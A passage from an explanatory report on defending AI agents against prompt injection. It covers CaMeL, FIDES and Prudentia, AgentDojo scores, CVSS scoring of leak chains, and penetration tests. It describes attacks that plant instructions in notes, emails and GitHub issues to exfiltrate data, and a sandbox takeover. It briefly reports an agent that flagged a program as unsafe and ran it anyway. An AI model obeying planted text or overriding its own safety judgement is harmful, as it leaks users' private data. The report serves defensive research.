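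The CaMeL paper illustrates this with a harmless request. An employee asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address.

The planning model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python, and a custom interpreter runs the program one step at a time. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, the interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Suppose that the company shares the notes with the employee, Bob and Alice, and the document with only the employee and Bob. The program would then run like this:

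| Step | Result | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the latest meeting notes | The notes | Notes file | Employee, Bob, Alice |
| 2. Have the model without tools extract the document's name | A file name | Notes file, extracting model | Employee, Bob, Alice |
| 3. Have the same model extract Bob's address | An email address | Notes file, extracting model | Employee, Bob, Alice |
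| 4. Fetch the document | The document | Company drive, file name | Employee, Bob |
| 5. Send the document to the address | Sent only if the tags allow it | | |

Normally the address belongs to Bob, who is one of the document's permitted readers, so the interpreter sends the email. Suppose someone has altered the notes so that step 3 returns an outsider's address. The program doesn't change, because the planning model wrote it before anything read the notes. At step 5 the interpreter compares the new address with the document's permitted readers, finds no match and blocks the email. The altered notes misled the extracting model, but their wording can't influence the final check because it is an ordinary comparison.

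If the attacker had changed the file name instead, Bob might have received the wrong document, but only one he was already allowed to read. CaMeL can therefore guarantee that data reaches only people allowed to read it, but not that the agent does the task correctly.

The company could also adopt a rule Willison describes, which lets the agent send mail without asking only to known, trusted addresses. This rule would interrupt the honest version of the task if Bob were a new contact.

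In the leak formula, CaMeL makes U false for the model that chooses the tools, and its rules make E false for recipients who aren't entitled to the data. The design also helps with privacy, because the company that provides the planning model never sees the notes or the document, and the extracting model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer.

CaMeL discovers a forbidden step only when the program reaches it, so an agent may do most of a long task before it fails. CaMeLoT, a 2026 extension, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of its possible paths and tests them against rules such as

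Always(isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host))

meaning that the agent never disconnects a computer from the network without approval. If one path breaks the rule, the planning model receives that path as an example and can revise the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### FIDES: labels that limit where data may go

Microsoft's FIDES uses similar ideas but lets the agent adapt its plan to what it finds. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. Anything derived from two pieces of data gets the stricter version of each label:

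readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is.

FIDES can enforce two rules on tool calls:

- A call with serious consequences, such as a payment, may run only if trusted data alone led to the decision and its inputs.
- A call that sends data out may run only if R ⊆ S, where R is everyone who would receive the data and S is everyone allowed to read it.

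The payment rule stops a planted instruction from triggering the action. The rule about readers limits what a successful injection can leak, but doesn't stop the injection itself. It should also catch some leaks that involve no planted instruction, such as those in GapLeak, if the labels on the private records exclude the website with the form.

As with taint analysis, simple labelling would soon mark nearly everything a mail assistant writes as untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. If the planning model needs information about the contents, it can send a narrow question to a model that has no tools.

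Suppose the employee asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The model without tools reads the emails and returns only yes or no. This one-bit answer is too small to contain an instruction, so a company can reasonably let it influence the calendar. The planning model can also open a variable and read everything in it, but the rules then restrict its actions. In CaMeL, outside data can only select between branches that the planning model has already written.

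By default, FIDES checks only tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. This would leave Copilot's picture channel open, but Costa and colleagues note that a designer can also apply the check to replies.

### What AgentDojo shows about protection and cost

AgentDojo is the usual test for these designs. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, travel bookings, a bank and the messaging app Slack. It also has about 35 attack goals, which testers plant as instructions in the emails, files and other data the agent reads. The testers count how many attack goals the agent carries out and how many of the user's tasks it completes.

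The table gives the results for FIDES and simpler agents, all using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The percentages are averages of the published figures for the four settings.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 152 | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 0 | 41.9% |
| Agent that hides every tool result, no rules | 0 | 46.5% |
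| FIDES, rules switched off | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES, rules switched on | 0 | 50.0% |

The zeros depend on two decisions by the researchers. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its rules on, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none had really succeeded. They also labelled as untrusted exactly the types of data where AgentDojo plants instructions. A real company has no list of where attackers will plant instructions, so the result is good evidence that the enforcement works but little evidence that a company would label its own data correctly.

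Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules. With o1, an early reasoning model, the advantage grew to 16 points. But FIDES with GPT-4o completed about 34 points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent without rules. The paper's introduction gives the loss from hiding data as 6.3%, while its detailed results give 23.7 points.

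Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that comparing FIDES with an unprotected agent is unfair. Many products ask the user to approve any action with consequences, so an ordinary agent reaches its high score only if somebody keeps approving its actions. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without any approvals. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own successor to FIDES, Prudentia, 59.1%.

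Prudentia needs fewer approvals because its planning model has access to the rules and can take them into account. With o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals across the completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). The researchers' argument is convincing for a product that asks before acting, but less so for agents that don't, such as the Salesforce agent that posted in Slack without confirmation.

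The newest scores for CaMeL come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026), which divided AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5. CaMeL reduced the average rate across the five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. CaMeL ran without any rules about data, so the reduction reflects only the separation of the plan from the untrusted text.

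Every remaining successful attack worked because one agent passed outside text to another as though it were a trusted instruction. A guarantee for each agent therefore doesn't necessarily cover the whole team. The researchers' extended version keeps instructions and data separate when agents communicate, and no attack succeeded against it.

On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 points on average, but by only 13.4 on the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extended version reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average and by less than one point on those two models. Stronger models seem better at writing a complete plan in advance, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

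*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models and found similar results. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the models.

CaMeL has other drawbacks. In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), it was significantly slower than filters or prompt changes, because the programs it writes are longer than an ordinary tool call. Developers also have to describe the exact format of every tool's results, since the planning model writes code to handle those results before it has seen any. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest job that developers do once for each set of tools.

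### The case for layers

David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use of a language model. Buyers should be wary of any product that promises to "stop" prompt injection.

David C's statement is consistent with the results for CaMeL because it describes the model, and CaMeL doesn't make the model immune. In the example with Bob's document, the altered notes still misled the extracting model. David C recommends concentrating on fixed safeguards outside the model and cites both CaMeL and the six design patterns. The NCSC article also includes a rule, taken from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, an agent would have almost no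 privileges while reading a stranger's email.

David C also recommends layered defences. Marking outside text as data can make an attack harder, and logging failed tool calls can expose an attacker who is still refining one. Meta calls for defence in depth too, partly because a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

The best argument for layers is that structural designs are not meant to cover every danger. FIDES, Prudentia and CaMeL assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so they don't address a malicious user, a harmful tool description or a model that misunderstands the task. A company can also add a classifier to an existing product without rebuilding it, and newer models resist many attacks on their own.

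Layers that rely on recognising an attack have a poor record, though. *CapLite* (2026) reports that 969 of 7,432 attacks (13%) across eight models succeeded against an AgentDojo defence that repeats the user's request. Ma and colleagues found that filters generally do worse against testers who adapt to them than against a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that even GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the limits of the test.

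*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested layers over a longer period. The target was a chatbot without tools, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the built-in safety filters off. Its system prompt contained three invented secrets, including an access token. An automated tester sent ten requests per round for up to 500 rounds and adjusted its requests based on the replies.

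The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 1. Each secret that appeared word for word added 0.30, the chatbot's name added 0.10, and longer phrases copied from the prompt added 0.05 each. A score of 0.9 therefore normally meant that all three secrets had leaked.

| Defence | First round with a score of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| A pattern filter and a classifier on incoming requests | 39 |
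| Rules against disclosure in the system prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| An instruction that the system prompt outranks the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| A filter on replies | Never |
| All of these defences together | Never |
| All except the filter on replies | Never; highest score 0.10 |

A short test would have made the defence with rules at both ends of the prompt look much stronger than it was. The worst score against it was 0.05 after 25 rounds but 0.95 by round 277.

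Deep and colleagues conclude that only the filter on replies is reliable. It leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks on its own and three more with the other defences. (The paper gives a total of 15,000 attacks, but six runs of that size make 30,000.) However, the filter blocked replies that contained text from the system prompt, and the scoring used the same kind of exact match. A secret that the model had encoded or paraphrased would have passed the filter and counted as no leak. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. Their result therefore supports only the narrower claim that such a filter stops exact copies of a known secret. Their company, Swept AI, sells the kind of testing that the paper recommends.

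The last row of the table is better evidence for layering defences than the researchers suggest. The highest score was 0.10, so no complete secret appeared in 5,000 attempts, although each of those defences had failed when used alone. The scoring detected leaks in only 23 replies. This was one campaign against one model, and exact matching may have missed other leaks, but combining weak defences clearly helped here.

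The chatbot had no tools or private mail, so the evaluation isn't conclusive about how to protect an agent. The most successful defence tested was a fixed rule outside the model, like CaMeL's checks. For agents, it seems sensible to use fixed rules first for data and actions that could cause serious harm, then add other layers of defence for dangers that can't be written as rules.

### What structural designs leave open

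CaMeL and FIDES enforce whatever rules they are given, including bad ones. If a company listed Bing as a trusted destination, either system would trust it, repeating the mistake in Copilot's allowlist. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the rules. Willison finds this worrying and says that after two decades of working with application security, he still doesn't fully understand the permission system of Amazon's cloud service. Carefully chosen default rules would help, but a company would still have to adjust them to its own data and staff.

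**User-approved releases.** Some transfers break the rule about readers for good reason, such as sending a confidential contract to a new client. Prudentia allows this if the transfer resulted from the user's request and not from any untrusted text. It then treats the transfer as intentional, so it won't catch a user who names the wrong client. In all other cases, it asks the user for approval. An attacker can't block the approval prompt but might influence the details it shows. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying the data's labels and origin, but leave the screen's design to future work.

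FIDES controls where data goes but not what people can infer from the agent's actions. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a specialist if a medical test is positive. A colleague who can see the user's calendar may learn the result from the booking, even though the agent never sent the test report. The timing and size of network requests can also reveal information. To prevent leaks through visible actions, FIDES would have to block nearly all such actions after the agent had read private data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

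The to-do list in Alice's email is a problem for these designs as well as for permissions, because the planning model can't write the steps in advance when they depend on outside text. The researchers classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as depending on outside data in this way, including over 40% of those in banking and Slack.

These tasks are also the easiest to attack. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user let outside text choose the action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two kinds of task in which the user named the action. Some structural defences kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of task, but often by allowing the agent only to read, which also prevented it from carrying out the to-do list.

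As a compromise, Prudentia lets the user declare the email trustworthy before the planning model reads it. For a list of ten jobs, the user then answers one question instead of ten. But if a stranger had added one of the jobs and the user didn't notice, the agent would carry it out with the user's approval.

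## How are these chains found, rated and repaired?

Even a well-structured agent has gaps, so its developers still have to look for chains, decide which to repair first and check that the repairs work. Security teams have established routines for this, but most of these routines treat flaws one at a time.

### What a severity score counts

Vendors usually publish a flaw's severity as a score from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the non-profit FIRST maintains. A score from 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 or more is critical.

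The base score describes the flaw itself, whoever runs the software. In version 3.1, which Microsoft uses for Copilot, the formula for a flaw that affects only one system is

Base score = impact + exploitability

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. Impact depends on how much an attacker can read, alter or shut down. Exploitability depends on obstacles, such as needing an account or a victim's click.

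Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) rates SearchLeak as a serious loss of confidentiality with no altered data and no interruption of service. That gives an impact of 3.60. Exploitability is 2.84 if the victim has to do something and 3.89 otherwise:

3.60 + 2.84 = 6.44, rounded up to 6.5

3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, rounded up to 7.5

These match the scores that Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database published. CVSS 4.0 has a middle category for victims who take part unintentionally, which might have brought the two scores closer together.

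The higher figure, 7.5, is also the most that version 3.1 allows for a flaw that only discloses data from one system. A chain that can read an employee's entire mailbox therefore isn't rated critical unless the scorer counts some other harm, as Microsoft must have done to give EchoLeak a 9.3.

Microsoft's "critical" label for SearchLeak comes from its own separate scale. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists another Copilot flaw with the same label but a score of only 5.3, because the attack was harder to carry out. A customer who sorts repairs by Microsoft's label would put both flaws at the top, but sorting by score would put them below many less harmful bugs.

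FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against using the base score alone to judge risk. NIST, the US standards agency, states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

### Scoring a chain

CVSS rates individual vulnerabilities and has no formal metric for chains. FIRST advises analysts to name each flaw in a chain and publish its score alongside a score for the whole chain. Analysts may base the chain's score on the least restrictive conditions for an attack and the most severe impact.

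In FIRST's example, one flaw lets a remote attacker run code and do a little damage. A second flaw allows severe damage but requires an account on the machine. The first flaw gives the attacker the access that the second requires, so the analyst scores the chain as a remote attack with severe damage.

The clinic's booking assistant shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a reviewer treats the field names in the error notice as a small loss of confidentiality, with an impact of 1.41. Exploitability is 2.84, because the attacker needs a patient account:

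1.41 + 2.84 = 4.25, rounded up to 4.3

The lookup tool gets no score if the reviewer believes the prompt's rule will hold. But the full chain exposes other patients' records, so its impact is 3.60 and its score is 6.5. That is only medium because the base score doesn't reflect that the records are medical. FIRST leaves such adjustments to the customer. If the clinic marks confidentiality as highly important, version 3.1 raises the impact by half, to 5.39, and the score becomes 8.3.

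This method works only after somebody has found the chain. Until then, FIRST's general advice is to count only harm that analysts are confident an attacker can cause, which keeps the scores of informing weaknesses low. For example, if a flaw reveals an administrator's password but nobody knows whether the attacker can reach a login page, the analyst counts the disclosure but not the access the password might give. The advice is sensible, since analysts could otherwise imagine a disaster behind any bug, but it means that they score a leaked system prompt only for the text it reveals.

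### Medium prompts, critical chains and "minor" flaws

Alibaba and Baidu rated the prompt leaks that Yang and colleagues found as medium severity. The other four platform companies acknowledged the reports without giving a severity. Microsoft, by contrast, labelled SearchLeak and ReLeak's sandbox flaw critical.

These ratings are compatible, since most leaked prompts only give an attacker information. But a single rating for all prompt leaks is too coarse. It would make more sense to rate each leak by what the prompt contains and what the agent's tools can do.

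Whether a flaw is minor is a judgement. In June 2026, Taler wrote for Varonis that each of SearchLeak's flaws "might seem manageable" individually. Two months later, Varonis wrote that each flaw in CoSnitch "poses a serious risk on its own", although both chains began with much the same weakness, a link that made Copilot carry out a stranger's request.

The surrounding system may explain some of the difference. In CoSnitch, Copilot could fetch an attacker's address directly, so the link depended less on other flaws than it did in SearchLeak. The wording may also reflect the articles' different emphases. Either way, a reviewer who gives a low rating should write down what it depends on. If the clinic's reviewer had written "Low, provided the lookup tool returns only this patient's bookings", they would have known to check the lookup tool.

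### Following the data

A reviewer can look for chains by drawing how data moves through the agent and marking every source of text that an outsider can influence (U), every private store the agent can open (R) and every outward channel (E). Each route that joins a U, an R and an E is a possible leak.

Suppose a company's accounts assistant reads suppliers' emails and uploaded invoices. It can open supplier contracts and the payroll. Data can leave through pictures in its replies, web pages it fetches and emails it sends. If nothing keeps these apart, the number of paths is

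2 sources × 2 stores × 3 channels = 12

The reviewer can then compare repairs by the number of paths each one closes:

| Repair | Paths closed | Paths left |
|---|---|---|
| Block pictures from outside servers | 4 | 8 |
| Remove access to the payroll | 6 | 6 |
| Send all picture and page requests through one gateway that contacts only approved sites | 8 | 4 |

The gateway is the best place to start, because it fixes unrestricted web requests, the weakness that appears in the most paths. Removing the payroll as well leaves two paths, both of which leak contracts by email. A list of approved recipients would not fully close these, because a supplier on the list could receive a competitor's contract. The software has to check that each contract goes only to the supplier it belongs to.

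Counting paths is only a starting point for deciding what to repair first. The payroll may be so sensitive that the company removes it before doing anything else, especially if the assistant never needed it. The time each repair takes also matters, since it can range from an afternoon to months.

The drawing also has to continue past the first destination, to wherever a service such as Bing might forward the data. If a vendor promises that a component can't reach the internet, as Microsoft did for Copilot's sandbox, the reviewer should test that promise. It also helps to note whether a fixed rule or only the model's cooperation blocks each path, since a path blocked only by cooperation still counts as open.

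### What professional testers found

Penetration testers are specialists who attack a company's systems with its permission. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on two proprietary agent products that their team at IBM Research tested in 2025. They wanted to know whether the stricter reviews of commercial software had kept out the weaknesses common in open-source agents, and found that the reviews had not done so in these two products.

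One coding assistant read GitHub issues and proposed fixes. Someone with no access beyond posting an issue could distort those proposals and take control of the environment where the assistant ran. That environment had access to stored copies of other repositories that used the assistant.

The developers had relied on three safeguards:

- **The owner's approval.** The assistant started only when a repository's owner tagged a report, which the developers treated as consent to everything it did next. But a report could contain text that GitHub's display hid from the owner and the assistant still read.
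- **Lists of permitted and forbidden commands.** The software compared commands with fixed text patterns. Some permitted commands had little-known functions that could start other programs.
- **The existing cloud security.** Its monitoring looked for suspicious activity from outside. The agent acted from a trusted internal service, so nothing raised an alarm.

As in the clinic, each safeguard depended on an untested assumption. The assistant also gave detailed feedback when an attack failed, and anyone could practise on their own repository before attacking a more valuable one.

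The other product let customers build their own agents. Its developers had set few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before deploying an agent. The testers could run any code on the company's servers, where they found security certificates, internal addresses and files left over from earlier sessions, which might have let one customer see another's data. The model once identified a program as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway.

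Eykholt and colleagues recommend isolating any code an agent runs, restricting its network access to approved addresses, basing each tool's access on the current task, and checking inputs and outputs. They also recommend recording the agent's steps, which the products did not always do. Without this record, a company may see that a file left its servers but not why the agent sent it.

Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are. The testers also had the first product's source code, though they believe a determined outsider could have worked out the same things more slowly.

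The security company Praetorian describes testing a desktop assistant that a client had built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to manage records in another company's software. The client had put strict rules in the system prompt, repeated them before every message and added fixed checks against accidental disclosure. Praetorian had another language model question the assistant hundreds of times, and these main safeguards worked.

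The testers instead got in through the assistant's ability to handle uploaded files and run programs. The model refused every program it recognised as dangerous or couldn't understand, but it misjudged one as harmless. That gave the testers control of the sandbox, which contained the system prompts, the tool definitions and the code of the server that ran the assistant's connections. They did not access any customer data, and the client has since repaired the flaw.

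The client had assumed that the model could reliably tell whether a program was safe. Praetorian recommended that the operating system refuse to run uploaded programs, that the software check a file's contents instead of trusting its name, and that the sandbox be able to contact only the few services it needed. Praetorian sells continuous testing, so it gains from such stories, but its main repairs are ordinary software rules that a client can apply without buying anything from it.

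### Which flaws get a public record

The CVE register gives each publicly listed vulnerability a number, so that customers and vendors know they are discussing the same one. The number is most useful when customers have to install an update, which they don't for Copilot. Microsoft still issued one for SearchLeak, stating in the record that the purpose was "to provide further transparency".

That transparency is limited. The SearchLeak record has one number for three flaws and classifies them all as command injection. It doesn't mention the late cleaning of replies or the request that Bing forwarded, so a developer who read only the register would not learn to check for either.

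Vendors also count flaws differently. CoSnitch's three flaws share one CVE number, while ReLeak's three chains have one each. According to Faisal, two of the ReLeak numbers were still marked "reserved" when the story appeared on 5 December, meaning their full records were not yet public. SalesBleed seems to have no number. EmailGPT's flaw has one, although its developers never answered the people who reported it. A product's CVE count is therefore a poor measure of how many weaknesses it has had or how well its maker repairs them.

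Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have a similar difficulty with AI. Alibaba and Baidu gave Yang and colleagues bounty acknowledgments for the prompt leaks. But the researchers quote an OpenAI policy that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they aren't separate bugs that a developer can directly fix.

It is reasonable to call it a model problem when a model sometimes reveals its prompt, because no single line of code causes that and the same request may fail the next time. That is a much weaker reason to reject a leak chain, because most chains include at least one ordinary bug that a company can fix, such as a service that forwards requests or a filter that runs too late. If a bounty program sorts reports by how the attack begins, it may reject a chain as a model problem and never examine the repairable parts.

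### How long repairs took

The published dates allow a rough comparison:

| Flaw | Reported | Repaired | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLeak, code interpreter | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 28–50 days |
| SalesBleed, address filter | 1 June 2026 | 18 or 19 August 2026 | 78–79 days |
| ReLeak, saved files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 83–105 days |
| ReLeak, pictures through Bing | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | 87–109 days |
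| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May 2025 | 90–150 days |
| SalesBleed, confirmation in Slack | 1 June 2026 | By 21 September 2026 | Up to 112 days |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230–260 days |

SearchLeak is missing because Varonis did not publish the date of its report. Microsoft's record of 4 June 2026 already describes the flaw as fully repaired.

A typical repair took about three months. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, so most of these repairs were near or past a common deadline. Fixing CoSnitch took more than twice as long, and neither Varonis nor Microsoft has explained why.

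The real average is probably worse. Researchers usually wait for a repair before they publish, so unrepaired flaws are less likely to become public. Some still become public, as with Windsurf and Rein Security's unnamed retailer.

Customers normally aren't told about a flaw during these months, so only limits already in place can protect them. Varonis advises companies to review which accounts are connected to Copilot and remove those that staff don't need. Doing so beforehand would have reduced what CoSnitch could reach throughout the eight months when only Varonis and Microsoft were supposed to know about it.

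### Keeping a repaired chain closed

A lasting repair has to fix every weakness that enabled the chain, and other places where the same mistake occurs, because attackers can use any that remain in another chain.

When a company repairs a flaw in one product, it should look for the same design in its others. Taler writes that Varonis first found the link weakness in the consumer version of Copilot, in an earlier attack called Reprompt, and was surprised that it also worked in the business version, which was supposed to have stronger protections.

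The same applies to outward channels. Taler advises treating every permitted site that fetches addresses on request as a possible way out.

The vendor should then turn the chain into a permanent test. Testers can put a harmless marker in a private store, assume that the attacker has already misled the model, and check whether the marker can leave through any channel on the drawing. A test that instead replays an old planted email may pass only because the model now recognises the wording. The vendor should repeat the test whenever the agent gains a tool, file format or permitted site.

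Some chains also require cleanup. A company has to cancel any key that may have leaked. After CoSnitch, users needed to check Copilot's saved memories for planted instructions. Varonis found that such an instruction appeared only in the memory settings, so a company's usual security logs would not show which users were affected.

### OWASP's list and NIST's work on agents

Alongside its list for LLM applications, OWASP published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Its ten risks are:

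1. hijacking of the agent's goal
2. misuse of tools
3. abuse of identity and privileges
4. flaws in components from outside suppliers
5. unexpected code execution
6. poisoning of memory or context
7. insecure communication between agents
8. failures that spread from one part of a system to others
9. exploitation of people's trust in an agent
10. rogue agents, which depart from their intended behaviour.

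The list gives reviewers a shared vocabulary, and it covers much more than leaks. But one chain can involve several entries, as CoSnitch did with a hijacked goal, a misused tool and a poisoned memory. A company therefore still needs someone to work out how weaknesses under different entries could combine.

NIST's work on agents is more recent and less specific. In August 2025 it proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure agents, and the following month it began an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST also consulted on how to give agents their own identities and permissions, which is directly relevant to the confused deputy problem. These plans and consultations did not set rules that a company could test an agent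 against.
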